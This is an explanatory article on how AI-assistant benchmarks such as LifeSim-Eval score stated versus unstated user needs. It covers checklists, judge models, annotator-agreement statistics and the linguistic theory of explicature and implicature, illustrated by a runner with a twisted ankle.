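# Scoring AI assistants on what users ask for and what they leave unsaid

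## Stated requests, unstated needs and how checklists score them

Researchers compare AI assistants such as ChatGPT using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks score how well an assistant handles what the user asked for. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProactBench* that this leaves out a separate ability, noticing what the user needs but hasn't said. Some newer benchmarks try to measure both by giving the same conversation one score for stated requests and another for unstated needs, so somebody has to decide whether the user stated each need.

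One test case goes like this. On a Sunday afternoon a person goes for a short jog in a city park, crosses a patch of uneven gravel and lightly twists an ankle. It hurts a little, and the runner turns to an AI assistant. Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, list three things that this runner wants from the conversation:

- relief: a quick remedy for the ankle pain (explicit)
- technique: advice on running more safely over uneven ground (explicit)
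- prevention: ways to avoid similar ankle injuries on future jogs (implicit)

Suppose the assistant tells the runner to stop, ice the ankle and keep it raised, and to slow down and take shorter steps on gravel next time. That covers relief and technique. But the reply leaves out ankle-strengthening exercises, balance training, shoes and how soon to start jogging again, so it misses prevention. (One could object that safer technique on gravel already is a kind of prevention. This is a fair complaint, and it shows how thin the line between a stated and an unstated need can get even in a simple case.)

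If a grader gives this reply 7 out of 10, nobody can tell from the score what was missing. Another reply might cover relief and prevention but skip technique. Both replies meet two of the three needs, so an overall grade that counts the needs equally gives each 67%. With separate scores, the reply without prevention gets 100% on explicit needs and 0% on implicit ones, while the reply without technique gets 50% and 100%. A developer would want to fix different things in the two assistants.

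Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about single ratings in *UUBench*, and their data show that a good overall mark can hide a failure to address unstated needs. They tested nine "digital humans", animated characters that hold a spoken conversation, on 216 video clips of people speaking, and scored the replies from −3 to +3. All nine scored between 1.01 and 2.03 for overall quality, but all nine averaged below zero for addressing the needs that people conveyed through their faces, gaze, head movements and gestures. The quality mark covers whether a reply is natural, appropriate and human-like, not whether it meets those needs.

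The double score is simpler to set up with text. In *AURA* (2026), a language model gives every answer one score for the literal question and another for the need behind it, both between 0 and 1. The test used 100 questions written to hide the need, such as "where is X?" from someone who wants to know whether X is available. On the hidden needs, a literal baseline scored 0.223, an ordinary agent scored 0.733, and a system with an added step for inferring intentions scored 0.804. Most of the improvement over the baseline was therefore possible without that step.

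### Checklists and judge models

The *utterance* is the words the user sends to the assistant. An *explicit intention* is something the user directly asks for, and an *implicit intention* is a need the user does not state but that affects what a good response should contain. Benchmarks draw the line between the two in different places. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), for instance, counts requirements that users expect but never state as implicit. A *sub-intention* is one item in a benchmark's list of what its makers think the user wants from a conversation. The runner's three sub-intentions are relief, technique and prevention.

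To score a reply against such a list, researchers turn it into a *checklist*, a list of separate criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, define it as a set of yes/no questions, where each question may carry a weight for its importance. (A checklist that may carry weights is also known as a rubric.) Without weights, the score is the pass rate:

pass rate = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

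With weights, the score is the total weight of the questions answered "yes" divided by the total weight of all questions. If relief has a weight of 100, technique 60 and prevention 40, the reply that misses prevention scores 160/200, or 80%, up from 67% without weights. Weighting makes sense if a sore ankle matters more to the runner than next month's jog, but it also makes the missed need less visible in the score.

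Usually, a language model called a *judge model* reads the conversation and decides whether the response meets each checklist item. Human graders could do this too, but they would need a very long time to grade a dozen assistants on thousands of conversations.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used checklists to make judge models more consistent on 1,024 tasks from real chatbot users, not to separate stated from unstated needs. Each task had a checklist of 5–10 questions, which two language models drafted and people reviewed. One user wanted an essay on the G20 summit with more than 1,200 words, poetic language and references to ancient Indian history. The checklist has a question for each of those demands, and another on whether the essay has a clear and logical structure, which the user never asked for. The checklists therefore already mixed stated and unstated criteria, but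 didn't label them, and the judge model read the whole list before giving the response a single score from 1 to 10.

There is some evidence that checklists help. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, first had judge models rate answers freely on a few abstract dimensions, then switched to a checklist for each question that stayed fixed during grading. The Spearman correlation between judges, which measures how similarly they rank the answers and is 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.35 to 0.82. This is agreement among language models only, and judges that share a blind spot will agree even when they are wrong. Zhou and Tan compared checklist scores with human preferences. In 100 pairs of responses with a known human preference, one of their checklist methods scored the preferred response higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15.

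*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), by contrast, concludes that checklists are not consistently useful and that the field needs to define objective criteria more clearly, according to Zhou and Tan's summary. But there is no obvious way to score explicit and implicit needs separately without checklists, because a grader can't split a single score into those parts afterwards.

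### LifeSim-Eval and its four steps

The runner comes from LifeSim-Eval, a benchmark that appeared in March 2026 and is the running example from here on. Duan and colleagues published it that July in the Findings of ACL, a collection of papers from the main computational linguistics conference. The benchmark has 120 simulated users with ten events each, for a total of 1,200 everyday scenarios across eight areas of life: exercise, diet, mental health, childcare, elder care, education, travel and leisure.

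The scenarios, including the runner's twisted ankle, are invented but draw on real data. The times and places come from a year of visits that people in New York and Tokyo logged on the app Foursquare, which is why the runner's Sunday is in October 2012. Duan and colleagues had language models extract users' wishes from public logs of chatbot conversations and invent events that could prompt those wishes, producing more than 113,000 pairs of events and wishes. Their simulator, LifeSim, picks a pair that suits the user's profile and surroundings and adjusts the details to fit.

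The conversation then runs for up to 20 turns, with a language model playing the user. Its instructions include the lists of explicit and implicit intentions. It should ask for the explicit ones bit by bit, and should react warmly when the assistant meets an implicit need and with mild dissatisfaction when it doesn't. An attentive assistant can therefore pick up hints about the unstated needs from the conversation.

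Duan and colleagues have the assistant guess what the user wants before each reply. *Intent recognition* measures whether the guess is right, and *intent completion* measures whether the replies deliver what the user wants. They score each separately for explicit and implicit intents. All the assistants they tested, which were models from 2025 or earlier, did worse on implicit intents.

Getting from a scenario to those scores takes four steps:

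1. Generate: a language model drafts a checklist of what an ideal response should cover, given the user's profile and situation.
2. Select: human experts keep the items that they expect the user to care about.
3. Label: a language model marks each remaining item as explicit or implicit, according to whether a reader could recover it from the user's words, and human annotators check the result.
4. Score: three judge models mark each item as met or not met, and Duan and colleagues average their results.

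Labeling errors are easy to overlook because they don't change the conversation or the judges' marks. With the original labels, the reply that covered relief and technique scores 100% explicit and 0% implicit. If an annotator decides that technique is implicit too (the runner might have asked only about the pain), the same reply scores 100% explicit and 50% implicit, and the assistant seems much better at inferring unstated needs.

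### How to measure agreement between annotators

One way to check the labels is to have two people label the same items separately and count how often they match, though they can match by chance. If both annotators call nearly everything explicit, they'll agree most of the time even if neither has looked at the items.

An *agreement coefficient* is a statistic that corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

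kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that the annotators label the same way. Expected agreement is the share they would label the same way if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

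Two cases have 100 items each. In each case, the annotators agree on 90 items and disagree on ten, five in each direction.

| | Classes split 50/50 | Classes split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say explicit | 45 | 85 |
| Both say implicit | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced case, each annotator calls half the items explicit. By chance they would both say "explicit" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and both say "implicit" on another 25%, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the unbalanced case, each annotator calls 90% of the items explicit. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

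*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes the unbalanced case and a more extreme one. If both annotators say "explicit" on 90 of 100 items and never agree on an implicit item, observed agreement is still 0.90, but kappa falls to −0.05. High agreement with low kappa also occurs in real data. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's annotations of how AI agents carry out research. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067 because they judged almost all the annotations correct.

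Statisticians have argued about this since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox. Some treat it as a defect in kappa and prefer other measures, such as PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1. PABAK is 0.80 for both columns of the table, but it removes the paradox only by ignoring how the classes are split.

The low kappa for explicit and implicit labels seems to be a useful warning. In the 90/10 column, at least one annotator said "implicit" on 15 items, and they agreed on only five of those. In the 50/50 column, they agreed on 45 out of 55. Poor agreement on implicit items matters in a benchmark meant to measure implicit needs. But a low kappa alone isn't enough to tell whether the annotators were confused or the classes were just lopsided. It is sensible to report the raw percentage agreement next to the coefficient,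 as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for judge models, and ideally the split between the classes as well.

Cohen's kappa only works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of them, provided, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, that every item gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement:

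alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, applies alpha to any number of annotators, to data with missing labels, and to categories, ranks and numerical ratings. In one of his examples, two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095, hardly better than chance. Alpha also depends on the choice of scale. Another of his data sets gives 0.743 if the values are treated as categories and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers, because a numerical scale counts a small difference between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one.

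There is no agreed cut-off for a good coefficient, and James notes that not everyone accepts the thresholds behind the usual grades, such as "moderate" and "substantial". A high coefficient also doesn't show that the annotators are right, since two people with the same misunderstanding can agree perfectly.

Readers also need to know which step of a benchmark a coefficient describes. Duan and colleagues compared their judge models' average scores with those of three human annotators on 150 conversations and got an average alpha of 0.80. This alpha measures agreement only on the scoring step, so it would be the same even if half of the explicit and implicit labels were wrong.

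## How benchmarks define explicit and implicit

Benchmarks use "explicit" and "implicit" to mean quite different things, so an item that is explicit in one benchmark can be implicit in another, or belong to neither class. Whether an annotator has labeled an item correctly therefore depends on the definition used.

LifeSim-Eval distinguishes what the user directly asks for from unstated needs that affect what a good response would be. Duan and colleagues base this distinction on relevance theory, a linguistic account of how listeners work out what speakers mean. In one of their scenarios, a man at a gym is unhappy with his weight and asks how to burn fat more efficiently. His implicit intention is to find a low-impact workout without running, such as swimming. The assistant keeps recommending strength training and high-intensity intervals, and in his fourth message the man says he isn't looking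 to run or do high-impact workouts.

By then he has stated the need, but the item is still implicit. The label depends on what a user in that scenario would express directly, regardless of what this user writes.

### Requirements too obvious to mention

Nobody asks an assistant to be accurate or to stay on topic, but everybody wants it to. Benchmarks disagree about where such requirements belong.

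*EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds grading criteria for writing tasks in expert advice on the web. The paper defines a criterion as implicit if the user didn't state it, it is specific to the prompt, and a good response should satisfy it. In the paper's example, a user wants help drafting an academic talk on coffee intake and research productivity. The requirement that the response be an academic talk is explicit, while the requirement that the talk focus on big-picture questions is implicit. The paper also counts extremely obvious criteria as explicit even when the user never states them, such as staying on topic, or being correct when the task is about facts.

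This is useful because if accuracy and relevance counted as implicit, every prompt would have the same few implicit criteria, and assistants could easily score well on them. But it is hard to decide what is "extremely obvious". Wadhwa and colleagues note that some users leave details out because they don't know enough about the task, while others do so on purpose because they consider the details common knowledge. Anything a user considers common knowledge must be close to obvious, so the definition seems to give reasons both to count such criteria as implicit and to exclude them.

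Their measurements suggest that this affects many criteria. They calculated implicitness automatically, as 1 minus the share of words that a criterion has in common with the prompt, and asked people whether the prompt obviously implies the criterion. Human criteria from existing datasets scored 0.81 on implicitness, so they mostly used different words from the prompt, but their average obviousness was 0.73. So a criterion can score as implicit on word overlap and still seem obvious to a reader.

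*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines explicit and implicit requirements differently. It scores "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long answers, against 2,593 criteria that people wrote for 101 prompts. An answer meets the explicit requirements if it covers every point in the prompt correctly. Implicit requirements are points that a well-informed person would expect even though the user didn't ask for them. If the prompt asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, a good answer also mentions side effects or costs.

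The well-informed person can be someone other than the user, so an item about side effects counts even if the patient has never heard of them and may not expect to read about them. An implicit requirement can still be important, because Sharma and colleagues decide separately whether each criterion is mandatory or optional. They weight criteria from −5 to 5, and a weight of ±4 or ±5 makes a criterion mandatory.

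They also have four other categories, which include criteria that another benchmark might call explicit or implicit. For example, leaving out a topic the user said not to mention counts as instruction following instead of an explicit requirement. A clear structure counts as communication quality, whether or not the user asked for it.

*TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy as an implicit requirement when the user doesn't ask for it. The benchmark, developed at Samsung, tests assistants in 12 languages on office tasks such as translating, summarizing and writing emails. It defines implicit constraints as expectations that follow from the context but that the user doesn't state, including the tone, the language and conditions from earlier in the dialogue. Park and colleagues give the example of a translation task from an older benchmark, where a checklist of only the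 explicit constraints could let a mistranslation pass. Wadhwa and colleagues would most likely consider the demand for a correct translation too obvious to be implicit, and Sharma and colleagues include correctness in their explicit requirements.

Park and colleagues don't need a strict boundary between explicit and implicit items, because a response passes only if it meets every item on the checklist. Moving an item from one class to the other wouldn't change their results, but it would change those of LifeSim-Eval, which scores the two classes separately.

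### Requirements that an agent can discover

*Implicit Intelligence* is about agents that carry out actions on a simulated device, so its unstated requirements are mostly limits on how to do what the user asked. An agent must be able to discover each requirement by exploring its environment. The benchmark has four categories:

- Implicit reasoning: a user in a medical appointment asks the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb, which may require exceptions for emergency contacts.
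- Catastrophic risk: "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't cover active projects or files without a backup.
- Privacy and security: before forwarding a project's email thread to a new vendor, the agent should remove internal comments about pricing.
- Accessibility: a user with a vision impairment wants help setting up a video call, which requires high contrast, larger fonts and voice guidance.

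The agent sees the request and descriptions of the apps and objects it can use, but not the hidden rules. Two experts check that the agent could find each requirement without arbitrary tricks. They also check that the requirement reflects shared expectations rather than a quirk of the scenario's author, who decides what the made-up user wants.

*π-BENCH* (2026) also covers unstated requirements that an agent can discover, but it counts asking the user as a way to discover them. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a researcher and a pharmacist. Each task has *hidden intents*, which are missing from the opening request but which the agent can recover from earlier sessions, workspace files or a well-aimed question. In one task, the researcher asks for a one-week meal plan and gives a price range of 20–30 yuan. The hidden intents concern the researcher's body profile, a table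 layout, backup meals, and figures for protein, fat and carbohydrates.

Each hidden intent gets one of three statuses. It is "completed" if the agent satisfies it before the user says anything about it, "inferred" if the agent asks a focused question and the user then reveals it, and "provided" if the user has to volunteer it. ("Inferred" is a confusing choice of word, since the agent found out by asking.) The proactivity score is:

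proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

A separate checklist covers the outcome, such as whether a required file exists and has the right content. The simulated user eventually supplies every hidden intent that the agent missed, so an agent can score zero on proactivity and still pass the whole checklist. For example, if the researcher has to ask for a table and then gets one, the agent fails on the hidden intent but passes on the outcome. LifeSim-Eval has no second checklist. If the assistant at the gym had suggested swimming after the man complained, the implicit item would presumably count as complete, even though he had more or less told the assistant the answer.

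### Preferences and motives

PrefEval's explicit and implicit labels do not depend on whether the current request states the need. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built this benchmark from 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. The user reveals the preference, the conversation moves on, and then the user asks a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans, where jazz is a major attraction.

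The question about New Orleans doesn't mention jazz, but the preference is explicit because the user stated it earlier in a single sentence. It would be implicit if the user had either revealed it by accepting or rejecting options the assistant offered, or mentioned it in passing during a conversation of four to eight turns that was mainly about something else.

Duan and colleagues would label the jazz example the other way round. In the long-horizon version of LifeSim-Eval, the user reveals preferences in the first scenario and the assistant has to apply them in the last one. The only explicit intention is the request in the current scenario. Anything the assistant has to carry over from the user's preferences or past events is implicit, even if the user once said it outright.

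Researchers who label how users express preferences still disagree about what counts as indirect. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, say that their implicit preferences are "fundamentally distinct" from those in PrefEval. In one of PrefEval's implicit dialogues, a user asks for a "gluten-free snack due to my severe intolerance", which Guo and colleagues compare to one of their own explicit types. Their own implicit preferences avoid words like "prefer" and "dislike". For example, one user finds it hard to understand how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. Another, over three separate sessions, is willing to try the gym, can't stick with it, and then joins a group dance class and loves it.

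Guo and colleagues seem to be right about this. Someone who asks for a gluten-free snack because of an intolerance has stated the need. The PrefEval dialogue is hard because that sentence is easy to miss among other things, so it tests attention and memory more than inference.

A few benchmarks treat the user's motives as implicit. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), every message from the simulated user has an explicit intent, such as seeking information, and a latent intent, the deeper psychological reason for the conversation, such as a need for security. Both labels apply to the same message, so they don't divide a list of needs into two groups. LifeSim-Eval, by contrast, lists motives alongside practical needs. In one scenario, a man watches a clip about the dangers of daily fast food and becomes anxious about his own diet. His explicit intentions include getting dietary advice, and one of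 his implicit intentions is getting reassurance.

### Where the evidence for an unstated need lies

Many of these differences become easier to see if one asks where an assistant would have to look to find out about the need. There are roughly five places:

- *General expectations for the task.* Anyone who knows the subject would expect an explanation of a treatment to cover side effects.
- *The user's profile.* A record of a vision impairment is a reason to use larger fonts.
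- *The surroundings.* These include the time, the place, files on a device and what the user is doing. In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), a benchmark for spoken requests, they also include facial expressions and the way the user speaks.
- *Earlier conversations.* The dislike of jazz and the slow conversion to dance classes both come from here.
- *Only the user's own answer.* Nothing on record reveals the need, so the assistant has to ask.

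The evidence that a need exists, which is what matters for sorting needs, can come from a different place than the information required to meet it. In *AURA*, a user asks where Lin Wei is but wants to know whether Lin Wei is free. The agent can use a tool to look up the answer in the hidden state of the surroundings. But the evidence that the user cares about the answer comes from a general expectation about why people ask where someone is, not from that hidden state.

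The sorting does not fully match a taxonomy of user intent from research on human-computer interaction. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and classifies how each system treats what its user wants. One of its six dimensions is explicitness, which depends only on how the user expresses the intent. "Make it bigger" is explicit, even though the system has to look at the canvas to find out what "it" is. An intent is implicit if the system has to infer its content, for instance from a reference image the user supplies or from a log of computer use.

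So a need can be explicit even when the assistant has to look at the surroundings. If the runner sends a photo and asks "is this swollen?", the request is explicit. The benchmark for spoken requests similarly has separate categories for connecting a request to objects in the scene and for inferring unstated needs.

Earlier conversations and profiles can contain both explicit and implicit preferences. "I don't like jazz" is explicit, even though the user said it earlier, whereas the remark about treadmills needs interpretation. A "vegetarian" box that the user ticked is explicit, but a guess based on the user's shopping isn't. Where the evidence appears is therefore a separate question from how much interpretation it needs. This is also why the labels for jazz differ. Zhao and colleagues label how the user expressed the preference, while Duan and colleagues label whether it is part of the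 current request.

Another dimension, which Ram and colleagues call the gap, causes problems for needs that only the user can reveal. They distinguish three reasons a detail may be missing. The user may have a definite answer but not have said it (the runner knows about a race on Saturday), may not have formed an answer yet (the runner has never considered switching to cycling for a month), or may be happy with any reasonable choice (the runner doesn't care whether the ice pack is gel or frozen peas).

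Only the race is clearly a need that an assistant could miss. The frozen peas shouldn't be on a checklist, and the annotation rules of *π-BENCH* exclude arbitrary preferences that don't affect the task. The month of cycling is harder to classify, because the assistant's question might create the preference instead of revealing it. None of the benchmark definitions separates needs a user already has from needs a user would form only when asked.

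The five places are still useful for saying what an assistant has to look at, as long as one also records how directly the evidence expresses the need. (Ram and colleagues classified what systems assume about their users, mostly in writing, coding and design, so applying their categories to everyday advice is a bit of a stretch.)

### One request under seven definitions

Suppose the runner with the twisted ankle writes, "I twisted my ankle jogging in the park. What can I do for the pain?" The assistant can see the runner's profile, which mentions a stomach ulcer. Last week, in the same long chat thread, the runner wrote, "I hate ice packs." The runner also has a race on Saturday but has never mentioned it, and it appears in no record.

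The table lists six candidate checklist items, with brackets showing where the evidence for each one is found. The request and the items are invented, and the labels follow each benchmark's definition as literally as possible. Hidden intents count as implicit, and a dash means the item belongs to neither class.

| Item | LifeSim-Eval | EvalAgent | ResearchRubrics | *Implicit Intelligence* | TRUEBench | *π-BENCH* | PrefEval |
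|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick remedy for the pain (request) | explicit | explicit | explicit | explicit | explicit | explicit | – |
| Correct advice for a typical sprain (general expectations) | explicit | explicit | explicit | – | implicit | – | – |
| When to see a doctor (general expectations) | implicit | implicit | implicit | – | implicit | implicit | – |
| No ibuprofen, because of the ulcer (profile) | implicit | – | – | implicit | – | implicit | – |
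| No ice packs (earlier conversation) | implicit | – | – | – | implicit | implicit | explicit |
| Whether to race on Saturday (runner's own answer) | implicit | – | – | – | – | implicit | – |

Some of these labels are debatable. The table labels correct advice explicit in LifeSim-Eval because Duan and colleagues list "medically accurate information" as part of an explicit intention in the fast-food scenario, but it could be implicit, since the runner doesn't ask for it. Whether "when to see a doctor" is implicit in EvalAgent depends on how obvious it seems. The race fits LifeSim-Eval's definition, but it would probably never get onto the checklist, because the language model that drafts the checklist works from the user's profile and situation.

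Only two items, correct advice and the ice packs, are explicit in some benchmarks and implicit in others. For the other four, the benchmarks that count an item give it the same label, but not all of them count it. Disputes about labels are therefore often about what belongs on the checklist.

This can have a large effect on scores. Imagine that the assistant recommends rest, an ice pack and ibuprofen, lists the symptoms that require a doctor, and doesn't ask about any plans. This is decent advice for a typical sprain, but it ignores the ulcer, the dislike of ice packs and the race. Here is the share of implicit items that the reply meets under each definition:

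- EvalAgent and ResearchRubrics: 1 of 1, or 100%
- TRUEBench: 2 of 3, or 67%
- LifeSim-Eval and *π-BENCH*: 1 of 4, or 25%
- *Implicit Intelligence*: 0 of 1, or 0%

PrefEval has no implicit item here, and the reply fails its only explicit one. The same reply could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on handling unstated needs, even if everyone agrees on what it contains, though not all of these benchmarks report such a percentage.

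Because benchmarks define "implicit" differently, it makes little sense to compare implicit scores across them, even for the same assistant. Comparing several assistants on one benchmark is safer, since they all face the same definition, but the ranking may not hold on another benchmark. An assistant that knows a lot about medicine has an advantage when the evidence lies in general expectations, and one with a good memory has an advantage on PrefEval. The problem can also arise within a single benchmark. LifeSim-Eval's implicit items come mainly from the profile and the surroundings in single scenarios, but from past preferences and events in the long-horizon version. If an assistant does worse on the long-horizon version, the cause may be the longer history, or the assistant may be worse at using that kind of evidence.

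Benchmark makers could fix part of this by publishing, for every item, where the evidence lies and whether the user ever stated the need. Anyone could then compare assistants on, for example, preferences that users stated in earlier conversations, however each benchmark classifies them. The extra labels would give annotators more work, and annotators might disagree on them. One could easily put Lin Wei's availability under surroundings and another under general expectations.

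## What linguistics says about the line between said and implied

Duan and colleagues justify the labels in LifeSim-Eval with two terms from relevance theory, though neither fits the labels very well. They match explicit intentions to *explicatures* and implicit intentions to *implicatures*. An explicature is the proposition that an utterance directly communicates once the hearer has used context to fill in what the wording leaves out. An implicature is something a speaker communicates without saying it, so the hearer has to infer it.

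### Four steps from breakfast to toast

One morning a host offers a guest some toast, and the guest replies, "I've had breakfast." The host understands this as a no, although the sentence doesn't mention toast. To get there, the host has to work out four things:

1. "I" is the guest, and "had" means "ate" here, not "owned" or "received".
2. Taken literally, then, the guest has eaten breakfast at some time in the past.
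3. The guest means breakfast this morning.
4. People who have already eaten breakfast don't usually want toast, so the guest is turning down the offer.

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" in lectures in 1967. He divided what a speaker communicates into what they say and what they implicate. What is said stays close to the words' conventional meaning, so it covers steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is an implicature. On Grice's account, hearers assume that speakers are cooperating, for instance by staying relevant. A remark about breakfast would be an odd reply to an offer of toast unless the guest was declining, and the guest can count on the host to see this.

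According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference between saying and implicating also affects whether someone who means something false is lying. Suppose a guest turns down food by saying "I've had breakfast." The guest is lying if they have never eaten breakfast, but only being misleading if they ate an hour ago and would still love some toast. Most hosts would probably also call it a lie if the guest had breakfast yesterday and nothing today, which suggests that "this morning" is part of what the guest said, even though the guest never spoke those words.

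The theories differ on step 3. "This morning" doesn't come from the grammar, because someone who uses the same tense to say "I have eaten caviar" usually means at some point in their life.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory in their book *Relevance* (1986), put step 3 on the explicit side. In their theory, hearers look for an interpretation that gives them enough useful conclusions to be worth the effort, and they stop when they find one. It doesn't help the host to know that the guest has eaten breakfast at some time in the past, so the host takes the guest to mean this morning, which answers the question. The words and grammar provide an incomplete outline of a meaning, called the logical form, and any communicated proposition that develops this outline is an explicature. Adding "this morning" is one way of developing it, called *enrichment*.

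Hall and Mazzarella (2022) explain that the explicature can then serve as a premise for further inferences. The host combines "The guest ate breakfast this morning" with "people who have eaten breakfast don't usually want toast" and infers that the guest is refusing the toast. The host doesn't have to take these steps in order. The host has just offered toast and expects an answer about it, and this expectation helps the host work out which breakfast the guest means.

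The linguist Robyn Carston has defended this view of enrichment, and two of Carston's arguments apply to the breakfast example. First, the host can infer a refusal from "ate breakfast this morning" but not from "ate breakfast at some time", so it seems pointless to claim that the guest also communicated the latter. Second, if the host says, "If you've had breakfast, I'll clear the table," the condition is about this morning. Enrichment can be part of what the speaker uses the "if" clause to express, but it is hard to see how an implicature could end up inside that clause, because an implicature comes from the utterance as a whole.

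### Bach's middle category

Bach (1994), in *Conversational Impliciture*, agrees that step 3 isn't an ordinary implicature but finds it "misleading" to call the result explicit, since the speaker left those words out. Bach puts such cases in their own category, *impliciture* (with an "i" in place of the "a"). An impliciture is what is said with some missing material filled in, whereas an implicature is a separate proposition that the speaker conveys on top of what is said.

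Sometimes the hearer has to fill something in before a sentence can be true or false. "Steel isn't strong enough", for example, depends on what the steel has to be strong enough for. Bach calls this *completion*. In other cases the sentence is already complete, but the speaker means something more specific. Bach calls adding this detail *expansion*. When a mother tells her son, who is crying over a cut finger, "You're not going to die", she means that he won't die from the cut, although the literal meaning is that he will never die.

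One sentence can have both an impliciture and an implicature. "Mary has a boyfriend" normally conveys that she has exactly one (an impliciture), and the speaker may also be hinting that the hearer shouldn't ask her out (an implicature).

The philosopher François Recanati counts expansions, such as the unspoken "today" in "I have eaten breakfast", as part of what is said. Bach objects that sentences with the same grammar should get the same treatment. If "I have eaten caviar" has no slot for a time period, neither does "I have eaten breakfast", so "today" can't be part of what the speaker says. This is a good argument about sentences, but it doesn't explain why a guest who says "I have eaten breakfast" seems to be lying if they last had breakfast yesterday.

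Here is how the accounts classify what the host works out:

| What the host works out | Grice | Sperber and Wilson, Carston | Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest has eaten breakfast at some time | what is said | only a step towards the explicature | what is said |
| The guest ate breakfast this morning | implicature | explicature | impliciture |
| The guest doesn't want toast | implicature | implicature | implicature |

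(Grice never dealt with the middle row in detail. Bach thinks that Grice would have had to count it as an implicature, because it isn't close enough to the conventional meaning of the words.)

The disagreement is partly about terminology, since everyone accepts that the host has to infer "this morning". But a benchmark that labels items "explicit" needs a definition of the word. If it used Bach's instead of Sperber and Wilson's, everything in the middle row would stop counting as explicit.

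### Do ordinary people draw the same line?

Recanati argued that an account of what is said should preserve people's ordinary intuitions. Psychologists and linguists have since tested what those intuitions are. Their results are also useful for benchmarks, because the people who check labels are rarely trained in this theory.

Gibbs and Moise (1997) gave students sentences such as "Jane has three children" and asked them to choose the paraphrase that best reflected what the speaker said. One paraphrase was minimal (Jane has at least three children and may have more) and the other was enriched (she has exactly three). The students mostly chose the enriched one, even after instructions explained the difference, but they chose the minimal one when a story made it the sensible reading. They also mostly chose enriched paraphrases over implicatures. Gibbs and Moise concluded that people distinguish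 what is said from what is implicated, and that they count enrichment as part of what is said, as relevance theory predicts.

But the minimal paraphrases may have been unfair. Bach had already pointed out that "John has at least three cars" isn't a neutral report of "John has three cars", because the words "at least" are an addition and can suggest that three is probably not the exact number. So students may have rejected the minimal paraphrase because it suggested something the speaker hadn't, not because they thought "exactly" was part of what the speaker said. Bach also expected that many people, if asked to compare "I haven't eaten" and "I haven't eaten dinner today" directly, would say that the two sentences don't say the same thing.

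Nicolle and Clark (1999), in *Experimental pragmatics and what is said*, tried to replicate some of the experiments and got different results. When an utterance had a single strong implicature, people picked that implicature as the paraphrase that best reflected what the speaker had said. In the breakfast example, that would be like choosing "the guest doesn't want toast" as the best report of what the guest said. Nicolle and Clark suggest that people choose whichever paraphrase comes closest to having the same effect on the hearer as the original. If they are right, Gibbs and Moise's task measured which paraphrase best conveyed the point of the utterance, and people's choices are weak evidence of where they draw the line between said and implied.

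This is a problem for LifeSim-Eval too. If a user's message has one obvious point, an annotator may feel that the user practically stated it and mark the item as explicit, even though under relevance theory it is an implicature.

*Processing the meanings of what speakers say and implicate* (Hamblin and Gibbs, 2003) examines how people interpret utterances rather than how they classify paraphrases. The results suggest that listeners work with the enriched meaning, not the literal one. This fits relevance theory and suggests why people can find it hard to pick out the literal meaning when asked, since they may not normally stop to consider it.

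Doran and colleagues (2012) at Northwestern University used a different task. According to ScienceBlog's *New way to distinguish between literal meaning and contextual meaning*, people read short stories and judged whether a sentence was literally true when the context suggested more than the literal meaning. The sentences contained quantifiers, numbers or gradable adjectives such as "tall". A typical question is whether "he ate most of the cake" is true if he ate all of it. Some participants answered from their own point of view, while others answered as "Literal Lucy", a character who takes everything literally.

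People separated literal from enriched meaning more often when they answered as the character Lucy. They also did better with some types of phrase than with others, a pattern existing theories hadn't predicted. So people can find the literal meaning, but how often they do depends on the instructions and the wording. Explaining the distinction to people failed in Gibbs and Moise's experiment, but that doesn't contradict this finding, because giving people a character to imitate is a different kind of instruction.

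A benchmark could use the same method by asking annotators what Literal Lucy would think the user had requested. Annotators would probably agree more often. But Lucy would leave out enrichments that Sperber and Wilson count as explicit in relevance theory, so a benchmark that used her would need to stop calling its explicit items explicatures.

All of these experiments are about sorting what a speaker has communicated. None tests whether people can distinguish what a speaker communicated from what is merely true of the speaker, a distinction that many of the implicit items in LifeSim-Eval depend on.

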